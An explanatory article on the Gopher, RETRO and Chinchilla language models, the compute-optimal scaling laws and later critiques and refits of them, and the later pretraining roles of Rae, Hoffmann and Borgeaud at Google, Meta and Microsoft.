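# Jack Rae, Jordan Hoffmann and Sebastian Borgeaud: from Gopher and Chinchilla to Gemini pretraining

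## Scale: what Gopher was built to test

Jack Rae, Jordan Hoffmann and Sebastian Borgeaud are machine learning researchers who worked together on the first large language models at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Rae led the research on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model of 2021, and now works at Meta, according to a conference biography, AI Engineer's *Jack Rae*. Hoffmann is the first author of the 2022 paper on Gopher's successor, Chinchilla. That paper changed how AI developers divide computing power between model size and the amount of training data. Borgeaud is the second author of the Gopher and Chinchilla papers and the first author of the paper on RETRO, a smaller model that looks up passages in a text database.

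A developer can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so it has to decide how to divide compute between model size and training tokens before the run begins. In 2020 and 2021, developers usually chose to make the model bigger. DeepMind tested that approach at large scale with Gopher. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) later found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that Gopher had been trained on too few tokens for its size.

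### Pretraining and its arithmetic

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training a language model. The developer collects a very large body of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Its parameters are the numbers that determine those predictions, and training adjusts them slightly after every batch of text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.

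The measure of success is the loss, the average error of the model's predictions. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the error for that token is −log p, which is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a simple estimate for the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of these models. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working back through the network to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token,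 and for the whole run:

C ≈ 6ND

Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 5 × 10^23 operations. Published counts are somewhat higher. Hoffmann and colleagues use 5.76 × 10^23. *Scaling Language Models*, the 2021 Gopher paper by Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, gives 6.31 × 10^23, which includes the operations used to recalculate intermediate results to save memory.

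The formula also shows the trade-off. With C fixed, a developer who doubles N has to halve D.

### The 2020 scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many small transformers and found that the loss fell as a power law in parameters, data or compute. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. For parameters the law was L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a fitted constant, so doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, provided that data was not the bottleneck. Because these small gains were predictable, it was reasonable to spend large sums on a model nobody had yet built.

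The same experiments produced a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of data grew as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should build a model about five times larger and train it on about twice as many tokens. With a hundred times the compute, the model should be about 29 times larger and the data 3.5 times. The reasoning was that large models learn more from each token than small ones do, so it was best to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levelled off.

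The rule came from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and its discoverers saw that it would fail at some larger scale. Their laws for compute and data contradict each other at roughly 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute (about 9 × 10^23 operations), give or take a factor of ten. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but Gopher's compute budget of about 5,800 petaflop/s-days was already more than half their compute estimate.

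OpenAI applied the rule at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, cites the Kaplan analysis as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. OpenAI trained all eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million parameters up, on 300 billion tokens each. Other developers copied both the approach and the token count, as the numbers Hoffmann and colleagues collected show (the last column is calculated by division).

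| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

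Gopher's ratio of tokens to parameters was close to correct by the standards of 2020, although a recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes GPT-3 and Gopher as very large models trained on comparatively few tokens. Gopher used 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3. Under the Kaplan rule, that increase warrants only about 13% more tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on 270 billion tokens, fewer than the roughly 390 billion the rule would give.

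### Gopher

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, about half a year after the GPT-3 paper, on 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips. It didn't announce the model until 8 December 2021. In the announcement, *Language modelling at scale*, Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) described the purpose as finding out where a larger model continues to perform better and where it doesn't.

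To answer that question, the team trained six models, with 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. All six trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so any difference between them had to come from size and the compute that goes with it. The design has two weaknesses. Because the number of tokens never varied, the experiment could not show what training on more of them would have done. And there is no model between 7.1 billion parameters and Gopher's 280 billion, a gap of nearly 40 times, so when Gopher has a skill that the next smaller model lacks, the results don't show at what size the skill appeared.

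The training data came from MassiveText, a collection the team built for the purpose. It holds 2.35 billion documents, or 10.5 terabytes of text, and 99% of it is in English, excluding code. During training, 48% of the tokens came from MassiveWeb (web pages DeepMind had gathered itself), 27% from books, 10% from news, 10% from C4 (an existing public set of web text), 3% from code on GitHub and 2% from Wikipedia.

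Much of the work went into cleaning. For MassiveWeb it ran in stages:

- Google's SafeSearch filter removed explicit pages, and a language filter removed those not in English.
- Simple rules discarded poor text. A page had to have between 50 and 100,000 words with an average length of 3 to 10 characters, and had to contain at least two of eight very common English words such as "the" and "with".
- Further rules discarded pages that repeated the same lines, paragraphs or phrases too often.
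- The team then deleted duplicates and near-duplicates, along with documents that closely resembled its test material.

Rae and colleagues rejected the common shortcut of training a classifier on "good" text such as Wikipedia and keeping whatever resembles it, because they feared this would erase dialects and the writing of some social groups. To check their own pipeline, they trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on small samples taken after each stage. The simple quality rules improved results dramatically, and removing duplicates improved them further. Models trained on the final version did better than models trained on C4 on all three test sets.

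MassiveText held about 2.35 trillion tokens, and DeepMind trained Gopher on 300 billion, equal to 12.8% of that total. DeepMind had enough text for a run nearly eight times as long, but chose 300 billion based on how it wanted to use its compute.

The team tested Gopher on 152 tasks. Other developers had published language model results for 124 of them, and Gopher beat the best published result on 100. Reading comprehension improved most visibly. On RACE-h, a set of multiple-choice questions from high-school English exams, Gopher got 71.6% right, against 47.9% for Megatron-Turing NLG, a model almost twice its size. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 60.0%, against 43.9% for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8% for human experts. In September 2021, nine months after Gopher finished training, a group of 73 forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 57.1% by June 2022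 and 63.4% by June 2023.

Comparisons within the Gopher family show the effect of size more clearly than Gopher's records against other laboratories' models, because Gopher also differed from those models in its training data, as the paper acknowledges. Gopher improved on the best of the smaller models in its family by more than 25% on 79 tasks and by less than that on 57, and showed no gain on 16. On RACE-h, the 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 30.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so good data was not enough without size.

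On the fact-checking test FEVER, larger models were better at telling supported claims from refuted ones, but not at telling refuted claims from those without enough information to judge. Rae and colleagues concluded that the larger models knew more facts but had no deeper understanding of misinformation. Larger models were also better at recognising toxic language, but more likely to continue a toxic prompt with more toxic text.

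Logic, common sense and mathematics gained least from scale. In abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, Gopher did worse than some of the smaller models. The paper judged it "unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs" in certain kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. It suggested that the training objective was a cause, because a model that learns by predicting text can pick up many associated facts more easily than it can compress mathematics. It did not rule out that reasoning might emerge in still larger models. Later models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, are far better at mathematics than Gopher was.

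### Who did what

The Gopher paper has about eighty authors and lists their contributions by task, without naming an overall leader. Rae is listed first for the design of the model and its training, the coordination of results, and the writing of the abstract, introduction and conclusion. He is also the first author of both the paper and the announcement. AI Engineer also states that he led the research, so there is little doubt about his role.

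Borgeaud worked on more of the engineering: the model's design, splitting it across chips, saving its state during the run, the software library and the dataset. He is also listed first for the documentation of the model and data. Hoffmann helped with the design and with coordinating the results. He is listed first for distillation and warm starting, two attempts to reduce the compute that models need. Distillation compresses a large model into a small one, and warm starting uses a small trained model to give a larger one a head start. The team reported that none of its methods for saving compute was remarkably successful. How to get more from the same compute therefore remained an open question, and Hoffmann had already been working on it.

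### RETRO: looking things up

On the same day as Gopher, DeepMind released *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), which took a different approach to that question. Extra parameters help a model both by adding computation and by giving it more room to memorise its training data. Borgeaud and his colleagues tried to separate these two effects by moving much of the memory outside the model. Hoffmann is the third-named author, and Rae is among the last.

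Their model, the Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer or RETRO, works on text in chunks of 64 tokens. BERT, an older language model that isn't trained any further, turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its content. RETRO then searches a database for the stored chunks with the closest numbers, and fetches each one along with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. It can use these passages when predicting the next chunk. For example, if the text so far resembles the opening of *Hamlet*, the search finds the play and fetches the lines that come next. Searching the full database of nearly 2 trillion tokens takes about 10 milliseconds.

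The main comparison used the Pile, a public collection of many kinds of text. With 7.5 billion parameters, RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, which are about 25 times larger, and it beat Gopher and Jurassic-1 on most of the test sets. Across models from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, adding retrieval improved performance about as much as making the model ten times larger.

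RETRO could retrieve text from a database of trillions of tokens, so it might have done well by finding the test text there and copying it. Borgeaud and colleagues found that this did happen, and that RETRO benefited from such leaks more than ordinary models did. But RETRO still outperformed ordinary models when the test included only chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the closest match in the training data, so copying explains only part of the gain. Retrieval did not help on the Pile's mathematics problems or its technical chat logs. On a question-answering test, RETRO scored 45.5%, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without retrieval and 51.4% for a rival system designed for such questions. The index for the full database took up 93 terabytes.

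So access to data could substitute for much of a model's size, at least for predicting the kinds of text the database covered. A few months later, Hoffmann and colleagues treated retrieval as a way to increase the number of tokens a model sees in training, by a factor of about ten in RETRO's case. They took its success as a sign that performance might depend more on the amount of training data than people had thought.

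## Compute-optimal training: the Chinchilla paper and its critics

In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues turned that suspicion into a question with a numerical answer. For a fixed training compute C, which model size N and which number of tokens D give the lowest loss? Written out, the task is to find

N_opt(C), D_opt(C) = the N and D that minimise L(N, D), subject to FLOPs(N, D) = C

Because C is roughly 6ND, choosing N for a given budget also fixes D. The options range from small models trained for a long time to large models trained briefly. The best size is somewhere in between, because a model that is too small can't make use of all the text and one that is too large is trained on too little of it. Developers need to know how the best size changes as C grows, since they can run many experiments only at small budgets and have to extrapolate to the large one.

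The paper has 22 authors, including Rae, and marks Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Arthur Mensch and Laurent Sifre as equal contributors.

### Three ways to find the optimum

The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It then used three methods to estimate the best model size and number of training tokens for a given compute budget.

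For the envelope method, the team trained models of several sizes, each for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. They plotted the loss of every run against compute on one chart, found the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, and fitted a power law to those points.

The fixed-compute method compares only finished runs. The team chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations and trained models of many sizes at each one, giving smaller models more tokens so that every run within a budget used the same amount of compute. At each budget, the final losses form a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size. The team fitted a parabola to each curve to find the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to the nine results to show how the best model size changes with compute.

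The formula method fits one equation to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For a fixed compute budget C, the number of training tokens is D = C/(6N), where N is the model size, and the equation gives the lowest loss where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point, the reduction in loss from a slightly larger model exactly offsets the increase from training on fewer tokens. Solving for N shows that the best model size grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β), and the best number of tokens grows as C^b, with b = α/(α + β). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half.

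| Method | Exponent for model size (a) | Exponent for tokens (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed-compute curves | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With exponents of one half, the optimal model for ten times the compute is about 3.2 times larger and is trained on 3.2 times as many tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same at every budget. The envelope method gives a ratio close to 20, with about 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 205 billion for 10 billion, and 21 trillion for 1 trillion. The well-known rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this result. By the same projection, a model of Gopher's size would have needed 5.9 trillion tokens and 17 times Gopher's compute to be compute-optimal.

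For the compute Gopher used, the envelope method gave an optimal model size of 67 billion parameters, the fixed-compute method 63 billion and the formula 40 billion. The formula's lower figure later turned out to result from a fitting error.

Hoffmann and colleagues also repeated the fixed-compute experiment on two other datasets. The exponent for model size was 0.50 on C4, a dataset of web text, and 0.53 on computer code, so the result did not depend on DeepMind's own data mixture.

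### Gopher's loss, term by term

Putting Gopher and Chinchilla into the formula with the published constants shows where each model's loss comes from.

| Model | Unavoidable loss (E) | From limited size | From limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

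About 83% of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, which adds 0.03 to the loss, but its extra training tokens reduce the loss by 0.09. With these constants, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. It gave the model 70 billion parameters, the top of the predicted range, partly for computational efficiency. Both models have 80 layers, but Chinchilla's are half as wide.

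In March 2022 Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%, which was already above the forecasters' figure for June 2023. It did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual problems contributed by many researchers, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. On the RACE-h reading test it scored 82.3% against 71.6%. Models have long since surpassed all these scores, but at the time the results persuaded developers that a model a quarter the size of Gopher could beat it with the same training compute.

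Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than model size and the amount of training data. DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into adjustments of the parameters) and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a side experiment with 680-million-parameter models, the new set-up clearly beat Gopher's, so some of Chinchilla's advantage came from these changes. The paper also warns that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen the test material, and therefore puts less weight on tests of plain text prediction. It acknowledges that Gopher and Chinchilla were its only two comparable large-scale runs, with none at intermediate scales.

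### Why the 2020 rule came out differently

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between the two laws to the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text moves the parameters. Developers usually start with large steps and shrink them over the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model, designed for about 130 billion tokens, and took losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs. The steps are still large at that point, so the loss is higher than if the schedule had ended there, and short runs looked worse than they were. This made small budgets seem to need more tokens than they do, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly as budgets rose. The Chinchilla team showed that a schedule more than 25% too long harms the final model, but not that this accounts for the difference.

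Two studies from 2024 suggest that it mostly doesn't. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then removed its peculiarities one at a time, over more than 900 training runs with models of up to 901 million parameters. These are the exponents for model size on one of their two datasets:

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
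|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 set-up | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The warm-up is the start of a run, when the learning rate rises to its maximum. In the 2020 set-up it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the whole ideal run for some small models. Matching the decay, which the Chinchilla paper presented as the decisive step, moved the exponent by only 0.03. The experiment in the last row reached the Chinchilla result without any decay.

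Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference between the two results to how the teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table that gives each token its numerical representation. This table is a negligible share of a large model, but it makes up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate results for models of the sizes Kaplan's team used in 2020, and left out the embeddings as that team had. This gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when counting all parameters and 0.74 when leaving out the embeddings.

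The two explanations overlap because both involve compute that the 2020 study left out, and they differ partly because they start from different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, then corrected for batch size and got 0.73. Porian and colleagues mainly explain the 0.88, and Pearce and Song the 0.73. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence, since Pearce and Song trained no model above 5 million parameters. Both studies get an exponent of about one half after fixing the problems, so the Chinchilla team was right about the scaling but mostly wrong about why Kaplan and colleagues had missed it.

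### The replication and Borgeaud's reply

The most serious criticism came from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the formula method. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a figure in the paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They set aside five outliers and refitted the equation:

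- Published: L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28
- Refitted: L = 1.82 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2,085.4/D^0.366

The published version fitted the recovered data badly. It also contradicted the rest of the paper, implying an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter when the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Its confidence interval for the exponent a ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would require around 600,000 training runs, whereas DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. Their own 80% interval was about 50 times wider.

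Borgeaud replied publicly on Twitter in 2024, and Besiroglu and colleagues added the explanation to their paper. The DeepMind team had fitted the constants by minimising a measure of the gap between predicted and observed losses, but it had averaged this measure over the runs when it should have summed it. The average is hundreds of times smaller than the sum, so the fitting program, which stops once its progress looks negligible, stopped too early. The same thing happened each time the team refitted the formula on resampled data to measure its uncertainty. The constants barely moved from their starting values, which made them look far more certain than they were.

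The Chinchilla paper reported β as 0.28 instead of the unrounded 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a run of 100 billion tokens. This rounding caused most of the visible misfit, but a significant difference remained after Besiroglu and colleagues corrected for it.

The refitted formula agrees with the paper's other two methods. It gives an exponent of 0.51 for model size and an optimum of around 20 tokens per parameter. The correction therefore strengthens the case for the paper's main recommendation, though it also shows that the published equation was wrong.

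The refit also changes the account of Gopher. With the refitted constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's is 1.97, which halves the gap between them. Limited data still accounts for about 72% of Gopher's avoidable loss. The published constants implied that no model trained on 300 billion tokens could beat Chinchilla, however large it was. That was an artefact, because with the refitted constants an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 1.95 and beat it. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is also imprecise, since the refitted model is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 for budgets of 10^26 operations or more.

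### What later checks changed

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used a standard formula to recalculate the sizes of 50 models in the Chinchilla paper from their listed dimensions. All 50 results differed from the reported parameter counts, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. When they refitted the scaling law with each version of the counts, the optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio varied even less across compute budgets with the recalculated counts.

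They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to test which errors would overturn the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the ratio but leaves it constant across compute budgets. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model makes the best ratio change as compute grows, because it alters the counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones. Leaving out embeddings is an error of this kind. The study used Epoch AI's fitting code and kept the Chinchilla equation, so it shows that the rule withstands counting errors but doesn't test whether the equation has the right form.

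By 2026 the fixed-compute method had become the most popular of the three, with users including Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft. That year, *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues) showed that it gives slightly wrong answers even on noise-free data. The method fits a parabola to the valley of losses, which is not a true parabola. The fitted parabola still has its lowest point in the right place if α equals β, because the valley is then symmetric. When one side is steeper, the lowest point shifts sideways, and it shifts further if the experiment covers a wider range of sizes. On the published Chinchilla formula, the resulting error in the number of tokens is small, between 0.3% and 5.1%. Errors are larger when the tested sizes aren't centred on the true optimum, which nobody knows in advance.

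Using data from Meta's Llama 3, Czech and colleagues found that the parabola method gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the formula did. At the budget of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this error would waste about 6.5% of the compute, or $1.4 million. Even a large error in the ratio wastes fairly little compute because the loss changes slowly near its minimum, which helps to explain why the rough 20-to-1 rule has served developers well. Czech and colleagues recommend the formula method, which gave wrong results in 2022, but with a safer way of fitting it. For any given α and β, linear algebra yields the best E, A and B, so the program searches over two numbers instead of five.

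The choice of training runs also affects the fit. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, size and data rise together, and the fit can't separate their effects on the loss. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) derived a test for this problem and applied it to 24 published designs, 13 of which failed. The Chinchilla experiments passed comfortably because their ratios ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter.

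A harder challenge concerns the equation. It adds the size term and the data term separately, which implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, measured the losses of several hundred models and found that this isn't so: increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate gains. The 2020 equation had allowed for such an interaction and the Chinchilla equation dropped it. Their remedy raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k:

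L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. Letting k vary cut the typical prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The Chinchilla formula works well for balanced runs but fails for models trained on far too little data or far more than usual. The best ratios the two formulas predict also move further apart as budgets grow, differing by a factor of 100 at the largest budgets, and the new formula was closer to the optimum where the team could measure it. Extrapolating the Chinchilla formula to the largest current budgets is therefore risky, even though its rule held up at the scale of Gopher.

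The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is unlikely to be the same for all models. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derived an optimum of 60 tokens per parameter, plus or minus 38, from the Pythia family of open models. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepSeek's developers found that better data lowers the best ratio.

### Cheapest to train and cheapest to use

The analysis so far covers only training compute. Once in use, a model also needs about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes, so its lifetime compute is roughly 6ND + 2NT, where T is the number of tokens it handles in use. The second term grows with the model's size but not with how long it was trained. The more use a developer expects, the stronger the reason to train a smaller model for longer, a practice known as overtraining.

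The refitted formula predicts that a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter, to reach the same loss. Training it would take about 30% more compute, but running it would take half as much per token, so the smaller model would use less compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens after training. Below about 11 billion parameters, the formula predicts that no amount of the same kind of data would bring a model to Chinchilla's loss. These figures are approximate, since heavily overtrained models are among the cases where the Chinchilla equation is least accurate.

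Developers have gone well beyond 104 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, about 95 times the Chinchilla ratio, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. Google trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 8 trillion tokens, or 889 per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives another reason to train small models this way. Some systems have a model attempt the same problem many times, which multiplies the compute needed to run it. When that compute is counted together with training compute, a small overtrained model can be the most efficient choice.

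Czech and colleagues note that developers still often train the largest model in a family close to the compute-optimal point. The Llama 3 family includes a model trained this way and a smaller one trained far past that point. The 405-billion-parameter version used 3.8 × 10^25 operations and about 39 tokens per parameter, while the 8-billion-parameter version was trained on nearly as much text with one-fiftieth of the parameters.

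## Leading pretraining: Gemini, Meta and Microsoft

Developers can use a scaling law to choose a model's size and number of training tokens, but they must make many other decisions before starting a large run, such as which text to use, how to design the network, and how to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. In a large laboratory, a pretraining lead is responsible for making these choices fit together. Rae and Borgeaud have both been pretraining leads for Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Hoffmann went to Microsoft, where he took charge of an office that develops language models.

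### What a pretraining lead does

Borgeaud described the job of leading pretraining in December 2025 in his first podcast interview, The MAD Podcast's *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025). Much of it is coordination, because the researchers' work has to end up in one model. TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, a summary of the interview, gives their number as 200. The lead decides which small-scale results to trust, then combines changes to data, architecture and infrastructure in a single training run. "We're not really building a model anymore," Borgeaud said, meaning that the neural network is only one part of a larger system.

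Small-scale results need this kind of judgement because they often mislead. Vlad Feinberg, another Gemini pretraining lead, explained why in an interview that Wallstreetcn published in Chinese in June 2026 as *40天不睡、5人死磕，DeepMind主管爆Gemini大战DeepSeek惨烈内幕*. Nobody can test the largest run at full size beforehand. Feinberg compared this to practising on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR, a set of tiny photographs, then having one attempt at ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. A method can work well on the first two and fail on the third.

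For this reason, Feinberg said, researchers mostly design "recipes", functions that take an amount of compute and return a complete training procedure. A recipe is useful only with a rule that predicts the loss the procedure will reach, and he named the Kaplan and Chinchilla papers as the foundation for such predictions.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, shows how a laboratory can put numbers on these decisions. The Microsoft team found that the benefit of a new design or dataset often shrinks as compute grows. It therefore tests each change on a "scaling ladder", a series of models of increasing size that all train at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. For the existing design, the team fits a curve that relates loss to compute:

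L = A × C^(−α) + E

Here A, α and E are fitted constants. Suppose a modified model reaches loss L′ with compute C′. Solving the equation for C gives the compute that the existing design would need to do equally well, and dividing by C′ gives the efficiency gain:

efficiency gain = (A/(L′ − E))^(1/α) / C′

A gain of 1.10 means the existing design would need 10% more compute to match the new one. If the gain falls towards 1 on the larger models, the change probably isn't worth making.

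The choice of architecture also depends on how fast a model trains on the available hardware. Microsoft's model is a mixture of experts, which means that some of its layers contain many small sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. It has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion at a time. The team alternated these layers with ordinary ones, and compared this design with putting experts in every layer. One version with experts in every layer had an efficiency gain of 1.03 when the team counted operations, but only 0.82 when it measured training time, which means the alternating design could match it in 18% less time.

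After a large run starts, the pretraining team has to keep it going, which Feinberg compared to an operations engineer's job. For Gemini 2.0, according to Wallstreetcn, five people worked in shifts between Silicon Valley and Paris for 40 days, because chips could fail at any time and each interruption wasted expensive compute. Feinberg's team works on distillation, and he said Google had rebuilt its distillation software three or four times. He said a rewrite might take four months but could lead to a new understanding of how distillation scales, and that he could hardly imagine the results of Gemini 3 Flash without that work.

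Rae was first author of the Gopher paper and Hoffmann of the Chinchilla paper. Author order records credit for one piece of research, so it doesn't show who later led the pretraining of a commercial model.

Leading pretraining is also a narrower job than leading Gemini as a whole. *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* (thetranscriptdesk) lists four co-leads: Jeff Dean, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Noam Shazeer and Oriol Vinyals. They discuss product feedback, tool use and coding agents as well as training. The head of a laboratory also has to consider company strategy. Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that his long-term mission was to make the company self-sufficient in AI.

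Several people have led pretraining at Google, so it would be wrong to credit any one of them with all of Gemini's pretraining. Aakanksha Chowdhery led it for PaLM, which preceded Gemini, and for early Gemini models, according to TWIML AI's *Rethinking Pre-Training for Agentic AI with Aakanksha Chowdhery* (2025). Borgeaud is "a pre-training lead", according to the notes to his interview, so others may hold the same role.

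### Rae: OpenAI, Gemini and Meta

Rae left DeepMind for OpenAI in 2022. He contributed to the technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and then returned to Google, where he co-led Gemini pretraining, according to AI Engineer's biography of him. The biography is a reasonable source for his job titles but a weak one for how much of the work was his. It doesn't name his co-leads or the versions of Gemini he worked on.

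By the time of Gemini 2.5, in 2025, Rae had moved on from pretraining. In the *Scaling "Thinking"* episode of The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz introduced him as the technical lead of Google's work on thinking and a key contributor to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A thinking model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Google trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving a task but doesn't prescribe the steps. The model can learn to test a hypothesis, drop an approach that fails, or write a short program to check a calculation.

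According to AI Engineer, Rae also worked on the problem of models sometimes thinking for too long about easy questions. Google let developers set a thinking budget, which limits the cost and delay of each answer, while Rae argued that models should learn to judge for themselves how much effort a question needs. Most of this work is post-training, so Rae's latest work at Google was on reasoning rather than pretraining.

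On 11 June 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Taps Top Researchers From Google, Sesame for New AI Lab* reported, citing several anonymous sources, that Rae was expected to join Meta's new "superintelligence" team. AI Engineer confirms that he joined Meta and describes his work there as frontier-model training and reasoning. That description could cover almost any technical role on a new model, so it doesn't establish that he was Meta's head of pretraining.

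Meta released the first model from the new laboratory, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reported that Meta had by then spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment for the laboratory. Meta had rebuilt its training methods from scratch. According to a summary of its announcement on the developer site daily.dev, the new methods matched the performance of Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier Meta model, with less than a tenth of the compute. That is a large improvement over Meta's own earlier work, but it doesn't show whether Meta's pretraining had caught up with Google's. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Muse Spark ranked fourth on an independent index of model performance. Meta didn't disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods.

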